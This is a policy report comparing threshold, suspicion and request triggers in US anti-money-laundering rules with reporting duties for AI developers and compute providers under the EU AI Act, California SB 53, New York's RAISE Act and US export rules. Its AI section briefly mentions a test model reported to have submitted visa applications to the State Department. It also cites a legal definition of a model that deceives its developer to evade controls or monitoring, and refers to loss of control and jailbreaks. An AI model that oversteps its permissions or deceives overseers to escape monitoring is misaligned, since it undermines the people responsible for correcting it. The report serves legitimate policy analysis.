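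Coin Center, a group that lobbies for cryptocurrency users, had objected that a $250 threshold would put more ordinary payments under "warrantless financial surveillance". The phrase has some basis even though the records would have stayed with the firm, because officials can demand them and, since *Miller*, customers have had no constitutional privacy right in their bank's records. The stronger, practical objection is that firms would have had to collect details on a great many family remittances, while people who wanted to avoid leaving a record could have sent $240 instead. Nershi found transactions clustering just below the threshold at cryptocurrency exchanges, even when crossing it triggered only an identity check.

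The agencies never tried the lower threshold, so there is no evidence of how many investigations it would have helped. When they withdrew the proposal, they cited its age, not its merits, so the withdrawal doesn't answer the question either.

FinCEN has also considered requiring firms to report information they would otherwise only keep on file. Its *Cross-Border Electronic Transmittals of Funds* (2010) proposed that firms report cross-border transfers to the government, on the ground that this was "reasonably necessary" to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. US firms still have no such duty. A later proposal covered payments involving cryptocurrency wallets that people control themselves, without an exchange. Firms would have kept records of payments above $3,000 and reported those above $10,000, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and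 CVC Mixing Rules* (2026). FinCEN dropped that plan on 5 October 2026.

### Phone records after 2015

The history of American phone records is useful here because governments rarely switch from collecting records in bulk to requesting them. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' call records in bulk. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The public learned of the programme from leaked documents in 2013.

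A group of senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, to investigate. The board concluded in January 2014 that existing law didn't provide an adequate basis for the collection, as Adam Klein, who later chaired the board, told the Senate Judiciary Committee. Congress banned bulk collection under that law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 and replaced it with a request trigger.

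Under the new system, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request them once a court had approved a particular phone number or similar identifier. The companies then returned the records of that number and of every number it had been in contact with, so the search reached people two steps away from the suspect.

Suppose a suspect's phone has been in contact with 200 others, and each of the 201 phones has made or received 5,000 calls and texts. A single request covering two steps of contact would return about a million records. The government's published totals were larger.

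| Year | Targets | Call records received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million |

One target can be a group of people with many phones, and the totals include duplicates, so they overstate how many separate calls the NSA learned about. They still show that officials can receive a lot of data about innocent people even when firms answer only when asked. A 314(a) request returns a suspect's own account numbers, but an NSA request returned the calls of people whose only connection to the suspect might have been a wrong number.

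Under the request system, phone companies also sent the NSA some records that it had no authority to hold. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received since 2015, because it couldn't separate the unauthorized ones from the rest. It stopped using the system in early 2019.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020) examined the results of the programme, which had cost about $100 million. According to Setzer's summary, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail Records Program* (2020), 15 intelligence reports cited the call records between 2015 and 2019, and only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. One led the FBI to check a person and take no further action. The other concerned a phone number the authorities already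 knew of, and it led to the programme's only significant investigation.

That is a poor result, but it isn't good evidence that bulk collection would have done better. The board's 2014 review found no case in which the bulk programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Analysts had also needed a suspicious number before they could search the bulk records, so the 2015 Act mainly changed who stored the data. Both programmes may have shared a weakness, since phone records are of limited use against people who communicate by messaging app.

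### What a request-only system would lose

The phone programme lost little by moving to requests because officials had not been using the bulk data to find new suspects. Investigators also mostly use CTRs to look up people they already know about. But some teams read SARs to find new suspects, and a system that relied only on requests would miss those cases.

If firms answered only when asked, IRS Criminal Investigation would still get most of the names it investigates, because firms' reports start fewer than one in eight of its new cases. The loss could be larger than that, because reports also help investigators with cases that began elsewhere, and most agencies in GAO's survey did not regard 314(a) requests as an equally efficient substitute for CTRs.

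The share would probably vary considerably by type of wrongdoing. Fraud victims complain, and drug dealers' customers and rivals talk to the police, so investigators often have a name before looking at any bank record. Where nobody outside the firm is likely to notice a problem, no one can give investigators a name, and the firm's records will stay unread until the harm becomes visible or the firm deletes them.

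## How long does each trigger take to inform the regulator?

A bank can keep perfect records and still inform investigators too late, because a launderer needs only a day or two to move money abroad. Detection delay is the time from an event to the moment a regulator could act on it. When the information comes from a firm, the delay has four parts:

1. Event to notice: something happens, and later the firm's staff or software pick it out.
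2. Notice to decision: the firm works out whether it has to report.
3. Decision to filing: staff write the report and send it.
4. Filing to reading: an official opens the report.

A legal deadline usually limits only the time between a firm noticing something reportable and filing a report. The firm can't report what it hasn't noticed, and the deadline doesn't bind the officials who receive the report.

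### What starts the clock

The table sets the US deadlines, from the eCFR and FinCEN, beside the Australian ones, from AUSTRAC.

| Report | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| US currency transaction report (CTR) | 15 days | The day of the cash transaction |
| US suspicious activity report (SAR) | 30 days | The bank's detection of facts that may justify a report |
| US SAR when the bank knows of no suspect | Up to 60 days | The same detection |
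| Later US SAR on continuing activity (optional cycle) | 120 days | The previous SAR |
| US answer to a section 314(a) request | 14 days | FinCEN's posting of the name |
| Australian suspicious matter report | 3 business days, or 24 hours for terrorism financing | The moment the firm forms the suspicion |
| Australian cash threshold report | 10 business days | The day of the transaction |
| Australian international transfer report | 10 business days | The day the firm sends or receives the instruction |

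Cash reports are an exception because their deadline runs from the transaction, so it also covers the time the bank takes to notice. Banks can meet it because software adds up the day's cash. The Treasury cut the limit from 30 days to 15 in 1987, according to a notice sent to American stockbrokers that year, which is on the website of their current regulator, FINRA. According to the FFIEC manual, cash that arrives at night, on a weekend or on a holiday counts as the next business day's, so a bank has 17 days to report a shop's Saturday night deposit.

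A threshold trigger can be slow, though. Under the same eCFR rule, travellers who must report cash carried into the United States do so on arrival, but a person with more than $10,000 in a foreign account has until 30 June of the following year to report it. The Treasury may therefore not learn of a January balance for almost 18 months.

According to the FFIEC manual, a bank's 30 days to file a SAR begin only when it has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious. A software alert isn't enough, because an inheritance or the sale of a house can make an honest account look odd. The bank must finish its review within "a reasonable period of time", which varies with the case and the bank's procedures. It can't delay the deadline indefinitely by refusing to reach a conclusion, because the 30 days also begin once it has reason to suspect. Even so, the 30-day limit applies mostly to writing the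 report, and the investigation before it is held to a much vaguer standard.

If the suspicious activity continues, the bank may follow a reporting cycle that FinCEN restated in October 2025. The bank detects the activity on day 0 and files on day 30. It then waits another 90 days, until day 120, and files again by day 150. If it has no suspect, it can file on days 60 and 180 instead. If a shop splits its deposits again on day 31, the bank may therefore not report this until day 150, 119 days later. Banks may report sooner if they think investigators would want to know.

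In urgent cases, such as a laundering scheme still under way, the bank must immediately telephone law enforcement, usually the local office of the FBI or IRS Criminal Investigation, and still file the SAR on time. If it suspects a link to terrorism, it can also call a FinCEN hotline at any hour. A call removes most of the delay between the bank filing a report and someone reading it, but not the time the bank takes to notice the scheme.

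An approved section 314(a) request can take up to four weeks to produce an answer, because FinCEN posts new names every two weeks and firms then have two weeks to respond.

### One transfer under three triggers

Suppose a customer pays $12,000 in cash into an account on Monday 2 March 2026 and wires the money abroad that afternoon. The customer has never handled much cash or sent money overseas. The bank's monitoring software runs once a month and flags the account on 1 April. An analyst concludes on 22 April that the activity is suspicious. A detective opens a case on the customer on 20 August, and FinCEN posts the customer's name to banks on 1 September.

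| | Threshold trigger (CTR) | Suspicion trigger (SAR) | Request trigger (314(a)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank notices | 2 March | 1 April | 1 September |
| Bank decides | 2 March | 22 April | By 15 September |
| Deadline for telling FinCEN | 17 March | 22 May | 15 September |
| Days from transfer to deadline | 15 | 81 | 197 |
| Detective finds out | 20 August | 20 August | 15 September |

FinCEN receives the CTR six months before it would receive an answer to the request. But if nobody opens the CTR until the detective searches for the name, the detective finds it 171 days after the transfer, only 26 days sooner than under the request trigger. Under the request trigger, the information takes much longer to reach FinCEN, but somebody is waiting for it, so it is read almost immediately.

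The three triggers also give the regulator different information. The CTR shows the cash deposit but not the wire transfer, and the 314(a) match shows only that the account exists. The SAR describes both the deposit and the transfer. It is also the only one likely to prompt action before August, if a team that reviews new SARs happens to read it in late May. By then, the money has been abroad for nearly three months.

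A delayed request can also miss a transaction. If the customer had paid for the wire in cash at a bank where they had no account, a request posted in mid-September would have missed it, because searches for such transactions go back only six months.

### How long banks took in the FinCEN Files

Outsiders can rarely measure how long SARs take because the reports are confidential. The best measurement comes from the FinCEN Files, more than 2,100 leaked SARs that BuzzFeed News obtained and shared with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The consortium found a median of 166 days between the transactions and the report.

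If the bank behind a typical report used all 30 days it was allowed, about 136 of the 166 days had passed before the filing period began. In that case, an Australian deadline of three business days would have shortened the delay by less than a month. If the bank had no suspect and took 60 days, about 106 days had passed before the period began. Either way, most of the delay probably came before any numerical deadline applied.

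The sample is less than 0.02% of the more than 12 million SARs that firms filed from 2011 to 2017, and BuzzFeed News' *The FinCEN Files By The (Very Big) Numbers* warned that it was not representative. Some of the reports came from congressional investigations into Russian interference in the 2016 election, and others from law enforcement requests to FinCEN, so officials had already taken an interest in many of the subjects. Deutsche Bank filed 982 of the sampled reports, nearly half.

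The bias probably makes the delay look longer than it usually is. Many of the reports concern shell companies with accounts at foreign banks, which are slow to investigate. In more than 680 reports, the filing bank had asked for more information about a party to the transactions, and more than 160 times another bank didn't reply. Some banks in Switzerland and elsewhere cited secrecy laws. A SAR about three $9,000 deposits at one branch should take much less time.

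The measured delay also depends on when counting starts. ICIJ says in its guide to SARs that it counted from the start of the suspicious activity. According to BuzzFeed News, one JPMorgan Chase report from August 2014 covered more than 100,000 transfers over more than a decade. Counted from the first transfer, that report was over ten years late, even if the bank filed it within weeks of the last one.

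Some of the delays are harder to excuse. ICIJ found banks that filed only after news coverage, including its own 2016 Panama Papers investigation, or after a court filing that named the customer. By then the money was often long gone, according to Fortune's (2020) report on ICIJ's findings. A late filing could still give investigators account details that no newspaper had, but the bank's monitoring had not helped to discover the case.

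FinCEN could check the 166-day figure against a proper sample. The SAR form asks for the date or range of dates of the suspicious activity, and FinCEN knows when each report arrived. It could publish the median delay for all 4.8 million SARs filed in a year, counted from both the first and the last suspicious transaction, without revealing anything about any customer.

### What can be recovered in three days

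FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which began in 2015, shows the value of early warning. It handles online fraud in which the victim's money has gone abroad. Suppose a company's accounts clerk receives an email that appears to come from a supplier and wires $300,000 to a criminal's account in another country. The company or its bank complains to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center or to the Secret Service. Agents review the complaint and refer it to FinCEN, which sends the details to the financial intelligence unit of the country that received the money. That country's government can then stop the funds and return them under its own law.

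By April 2026 the programme had helped to stop $1.8 billion and recover more than $1 billion for 5,790 victims, according to FinCEN (2026). That is about $310,000 stopped per victim, so many of the cases must involve businesses or people with large savings. Since 20 January 2025 it had helped to stop $268.2 million and recover $157.3 million. Faked business emails accounted for $120.5 million of the money stopped in that period, more than investment fraud and phone scams combined.

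FinCEN says it is most likely to recover transferred funds if law enforcement is told about the transfer within 72 hours. In the example above, the 72 hours ended on 5 March, 12 days before the CTR was due and 27 days before the software flagged the account.

There is little evidence for the 72-hour mark itself. FinCEN's fact sheet doesn't break recoveries down by elapsed time or give the sums lost in failed attempts, so it can't show how fast the chances of recovery fall. Victims who complain early may also differ from the rest, for instance because companies with attentive finance departments supply better details. The totals do show that a good deal of stolen money can be recovered for a short time, and that governments can act quickly when someone tells them exactly where to look.

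This process starts with a complaint to law enforcement, which FinCEN requires, and not with any of the three triggers. FinCEN encourages banks to report the suspicious activity to it as well, but doesn't require them to. The victim notices the loss, knows which account received the money and wants it back. In most laundering cases the customer is the launderer and has no reason to complain, so the bank has to notice the laundering itself. Faster filing would do little for those cases unless banks also noticed the laundering sooner.

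### The price of a shorter deadline

Lawmakers could remove the vague review period by counting the SAR deadline from the software alert. But large banks dismiss about 24 of every 25 alerts. If the deadline left no time for review, they might have to file up to 25 times as many reports, most of them on inheritances and house sales that a short check would have explained. This would add to the over-filing that fear of penalties already causes.

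A smaller cut to the deadline would reduce the detail in reports. In a survey that Banking Exchange reported, banks said they spend about 21 hours on each SAR. That is nearly three full working days for one person, or about the whole of Australia's ordinary deadline. But much of that time probably goes on the investigation, which in Australia comes before the deadline starts to run, so the Australian deadline is less harsh than it looks.

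When the deadline runs from the moment a firm forms a suspicion, fear of reporting late can push the firm either to file before it has checked the innocent explanation or to put off admitting that it suspects anything. A firm that forms a suspicion on Monday has until Thursday to report, while one that is still "looking into it" has no fixed date. AUSTRAC has fined several remittance and cryptocurrency businesses between A$75,120 and A$187,800 each for missing reporting deadlines, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. From July 2026, AUSTRAC also reduced the information its forms ask for, although it presented this as a way to simplify reporting, not to help firms meet the deadline.

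American firms have 30 days to write a report, and the reports still contain many mistakes. ICIJ cites a 2018 audit by the Treasury's inspector general, which checked 39 important fields in more than 1.75 million SARs and related documents and found at least one error in 33.5% of them. More than half of the leaked reports that gave an address had a wrong country code, such as Switzerland's "CH" on an address in China. An investigator who searches by country would miss that report, so a careless entry lengthens the delay between filing and reading. FinCEN's managers replied that their reforms balanced data quality with "data urgency and usefulness". The errors don't show what a shorter deadline would do, and some come from carelessness that extra days wouldn't fix. But they suggest that the reports are already too inaccurate to give up much accuracy for speed.

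Some rules avoid the choice between a fast report and a complete one by asking for two reports. A bank with an urgent case telephones first and files the SAR later. A Rapid Response complaint needs only nine items, including the two accounts, the date, the amount and a summary of the fraud, and the victim's bank can send further details afterwards. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives firms 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach of personal data to notify the regulator, and lets them supply missing information in phases.

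Filing two reports takes the firm more work than filing one, and the early report is useful only if an official is ready to act on it. The Rapid Response Program has staff waiting for complaints, but most CTRs go into a database and stay unopened. If the bank in the example had filed its CTR on 3 March instead of 17 March, the detective would still have found it on 20 August.

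## Which reporting duties already apply to AI developers and compute providers?

AI developers plan large training runs months ahead, whereas a bank learns of a cash deposit only when the customer makes it. A law can therefore require developers to give notice before a run starts, which no bank report requires. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in September 2024, but it never took effect. As of December 2026, the duties that bind AI companies come mainly from the European Union, California and a new American export rule.

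### The American proposal of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building the most powerful AI models and from owners of the largest computing clusters. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey industries that matter to national defence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024. Boak (2024) reported the new duty three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

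In September BIS proposed to replace this single survey with regular reports. The text in the Federal Register (2024) sets two thresholds:

- a training run that uses more than 10^26 operations
- a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits per second

The first threshold applies to developers. The second applies to anyone who acquires, builds or comes into possession of such a cluster, so it would have covered the largest compute providers. A provider would have reported its own cluster, but not its customers or what they trained on it.

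Both thresholds are very high. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them to reach the second threshold. At full theoretical speed, that cluster would complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days, though real training runs are slower.

Suppose a lab decides in March to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August. Under the proposal it would email BIS by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covers activities planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the lab would have 30 days to answer. If BIS sent them on 1 May, it would have the answers by 31 May, two months before training began. If the lab instead decided on 16 April and started the next day, its first notice would not be due until 15 July, 89 days into the run. Only a developer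 that plans unusually late would have such a long delay.

The notice itself would contain little. Most of the information would come from the answers, and the proposal lists what BIS must ask about:

- training activities under way or planned, and how the company protects them against attack
- who owns and holds the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, and how the company protects them
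- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws
- anything else that bears on the model's safety or on national security

A lab can't report test results for a model it hasn't trained, so it would have to submit those in later quarters. BIS could also return an incomplete filing, which the company would have 14 days to correct, and ask follow-up questions, which the company would have seven days to answer.

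The BIS proposal combines a threshold trigger with a request trigger. Officials would know whom to ask because companies would have to notify BIS when they passed the threshold, whereas under section 314(a) an official needs a suspect before asking banks anything. The proposal also handles silence better than section 314(a), under which a bank that doesn't reply may have found no match or may not have searched. A company that had once notified BIS would have to confirm every quarter that it had nothing to report, and could stop only after seven such quarters in a row.

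BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. They would have filed at most 60 quarterly notices a year, compared with 21.5 million currency transaction reports, so a small office could have read every notice. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. The Defense Production Act would have kept the companies' answers confidential. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the executive order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS planned a separate survey.

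President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The order had required the U.S. Department of Commerce to collect the reports and had set the thresholds and the list of topics, so the department's proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lost its purpose. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The revocation ended the instruction to use the department's survey power on AI but left the power in place, because that power comes from the Defense Production Act, which the revocation didn't amend.

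### Europe's lower threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a threshold notice for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. A company that has budgeted the computing power for a training run can know this before training starts, so the European notice can also arrive in advance.

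In the Act, the "provider" of a model is its developer, not the company that supplies the compute. A cloud company that rents out chips has no duty to notify the Commission of a customer's training run.

Passing the threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which makes it less rigid than the $10,000 cash threshold. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk even though it passed 10^25, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or number of users.

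A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission, but would not have had to report it under the American proposal. The European duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Incident reports

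No AI law requires firms to report suspicions the way banks must. The nearest equivalent is a duty to report incidents. Both duties depend on the firm noticing something and judging that it must be reported. But AI developers report on themselves rather than on their customers, and they have to report only what has happened, not what they suspect.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

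The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
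4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind can apply before anyone is hurt. If a thief copies a model's weights and nothing further happens, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under this law. This definition is much narrower than the "no apparent lawful purpose" test that banks apply, so California will probably receive few reports. As with a SAR, the deadline runs from discovery, so it doesn't limit how long a developer takes to notice an incident.

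SB 53 adds a second size test, based on revenue, for its heavier duties. Only "large" frontier developers, whose gross revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They work like threshold reports because the duty to file depends on the developer's size rather than on an incident.

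The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to large developers. A company with revenue of $400 million that trains a model above 10^26 operations must report critical incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't. For the companies that can be fined, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to push anyone into defensive filing, but it may also be too small to overcome a developer's reluctance to report its own failures.

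Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has already followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a fifth of the time California allows. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

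New York also requires these companies to register through a state portal by the day the law takes effect. Registration will let the new office that enforces the Act know which companies it should hear from. The state can act against a company that fails to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds independent audits, which start in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from November 2026. Connecticut took a narrower approach, with whistleblower protections and internal company channels for reporting risks.

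The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt.

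### A federal demand without a rule

The US government has announced its own duty to report AI incidents, but the legal basis is unclear. In October 2026, a White House AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force issued a statement after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted visa applications to the State Department. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that all AI companies must notify the government of security incidents involving their models and fix them, as a national security obligation and not a voluntary step. The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

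The task force held its first official meeting a few days later and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of its leaders, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). The force gave itself 120 days from 15 October, until 12 February 2027. Until it names a legal power to require reports, companies have a strong political reason to report but perhaps no enforceable duty. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September doesn't create one, because its commitments to audits and outside evaluations are voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

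Several bills in Congress would make reporting mandatory, but none had become law by late November. A draft bill from Anthropic, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and would override some state laws on the subject. Anthropic's earlier framework limited such rules to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. The spending test would cover well-funded labs with nothing to sell yet. California and New York subject such labs to lighter duties or none.

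The draft would also require independent evaluators, who would review each developer regularly, to tell the department within 72 hours about any imminent risk on a defined list. This is closer to a bank's position than any AI reporting duty in force, because the evaluator would report on another company's conduct. But there would be few evaluators, and developers would know they were being reviewed.

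### Checks on who rents the chips

Most of these duties fall on developers. A proposal that the Commerce Department published in January 2024 would have required compute providers to report on their customers. It resembles the scheme Egan and Heim had suggested a few months earlier.

US cloud companies, and foreign firms that resell their services, would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who own them. A cloud company would also have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction it knew of in which a foreign customer could train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The executive order's provisional test for such a model was again 10^26 operations, so the duty would have depended on both a compute threshold and the provider's knowledge. The department could then have asked for more information, which the company would have had 15 days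 to provide.

The Commerce Department has not issued a final version of the proposal. The training reports were based on a Biden order that Trump revoked, but the customer checks were based on an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he first left office. The revocation therefore left the department free to finish the customer checks.

The department has instead approached the same problem through export controls. On 16 November 2026, its Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule. The rule took effect on 19 November, before the agency had considered public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. US rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centres in other countries.

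Exporters now need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use their chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power, which is about 750 H100 chips.

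At full theoretical speed, 750 of these chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations and about five months to perform 10^25. The export rule therefore applies at a much smaller scale than the notices for training runs. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the export threshold notably low. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has now rescinded, let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

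A licence application gives the government information before the event, as the 2024 notices would have done. The rule also depends on what firms find out about their customers. BIS expects an exporter to obtain and keep records of a data centre's know-your-customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. An exporter therefore gains nothing by not asking, unlike a bank that saves money by monitoring too little.

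Like banks, data centre operators have to add up a customer's rentals before comparing the total with the threshold. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at one site and 400 at another, the two are added together if the sites are "linked". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked sites are networked to share resources and balance workloads as one unit. Unconnected sites count separately, much as a customer's deposits at two banks do.

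If a data centre abroad began supplying such customers above the threshold before the rule appeared, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. An exception for systems that only recommend products or content to users requires a filing with BIS.

The rule also requires one routine report. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Suppliers to these exempt recipients must instead file a monthly report listing the companies involved, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. The report is due on the first business day of the next month and, like Australia's reports on international money transfers, is required whatever the amount.

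WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its powers but which Congress has not passed. A court could therefore still narrow the rule. Because the rule works through exports, it also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The January 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to identify such customers.

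Other governments may ask compute providers to report more. The Vanguard USA also reported that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Like the cluster notices in the 2024 proposal, these disclosures would cover the provider's capacity, not its customers.

### Europe's power to ask

The AI Act also gives the Commission a request trigger. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted and set a deadline. Developers can face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and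 it first used its power to request information that month.

Unlike an American agency using section 314(a), the Commission doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing before it requests information. A developer with no duty to notify anyone may still have to answer, since the Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations, well below the notice threshold, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Companies sell most such models openly, so the Commission can usually work out whom to ask. This is harder when a company has trained a model but not released it, and the Commission then depends on the two-week notice.

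### The position in December 2026

| Trigger | Instrument | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | US Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Developers with training runs above 10^26 operations; holders of clusters above 10^20 operations per second with links over 300 Gbit/s | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Proposal only; Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Threshold | EU AI Act, notice | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Two weeks | In force |
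| Threshold | California SB 53, risk summaries | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | In force |
| Threshold (any amount) | US export rule, chip shipments | Suppliers of advanced chips to US-owned companies in five countries | First business day of the next month | In force |
| Incident | EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | In force |
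| Incident | California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | In force |
| Incident | New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Incident | White House task force statement | All AI companies | None given | Announced, without penalties |
| Customer check | US Commerce proposal, January 2024 | US cloud companies whose foreign customers could train large models | 15 days | Proposal only |
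| Customer check | US export rule, remote access | Exporters and foreign data centres supplying more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power to companies from Macau or embargoed countries | Licence before supply; by 17 February 2027 for existing services | In force, with doubts about its legal basis |
| Request | US Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Companies that have filed a threshold notice | 30 days | Proposal only |
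| Request | EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | The Commission sets it in each request | In force; first used in August 2026 |

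## Would a compute threshold catch the training runs it is meant to catch?

Investigators open few of the millions of cash reports that banks file. By contrast, the thresholds the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 would have produced at most 60 notices a year. Compute also looks easy to measure, because providers already meter the use of their chips for billing.

A bank that takes a $12,000 deposit from a shop counts exactly the sum that the reporting rule covers. But when a developer rents 10,000 chips for a month, the provider counts everything the chips did, including experiments, failed attempts and the running of finished models, while the legal thresholds cover only the operations that went into training one model. Lawmakers chose the number of training operations as a rough indicator of what a model can do, and it has become less reliable since 2024.

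### How GPT-5 stayed under the line

GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model when it came out in August 2025, but the company probably used less compute to train it than it had used for the previous model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the compute behind well-known models, explains why in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, it improves at particular tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. Until recently, developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to post-train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. With these methods, a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training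 compute.

Suppose a model needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the newer techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training achieve the same result, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. If the first version took 10^26 operations, which is the American threshold, the second takes about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European one, with no loss of ability. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure and depends on the test.

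The group estimates that training took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). BIS's proposal would not have required a notice of the GPT-5 run, although the run was more than six times the EU threshold. GPT-5's scale was not unusual. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, or about 6.3 × 10^25 operations by the same estimate. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat its rivals.

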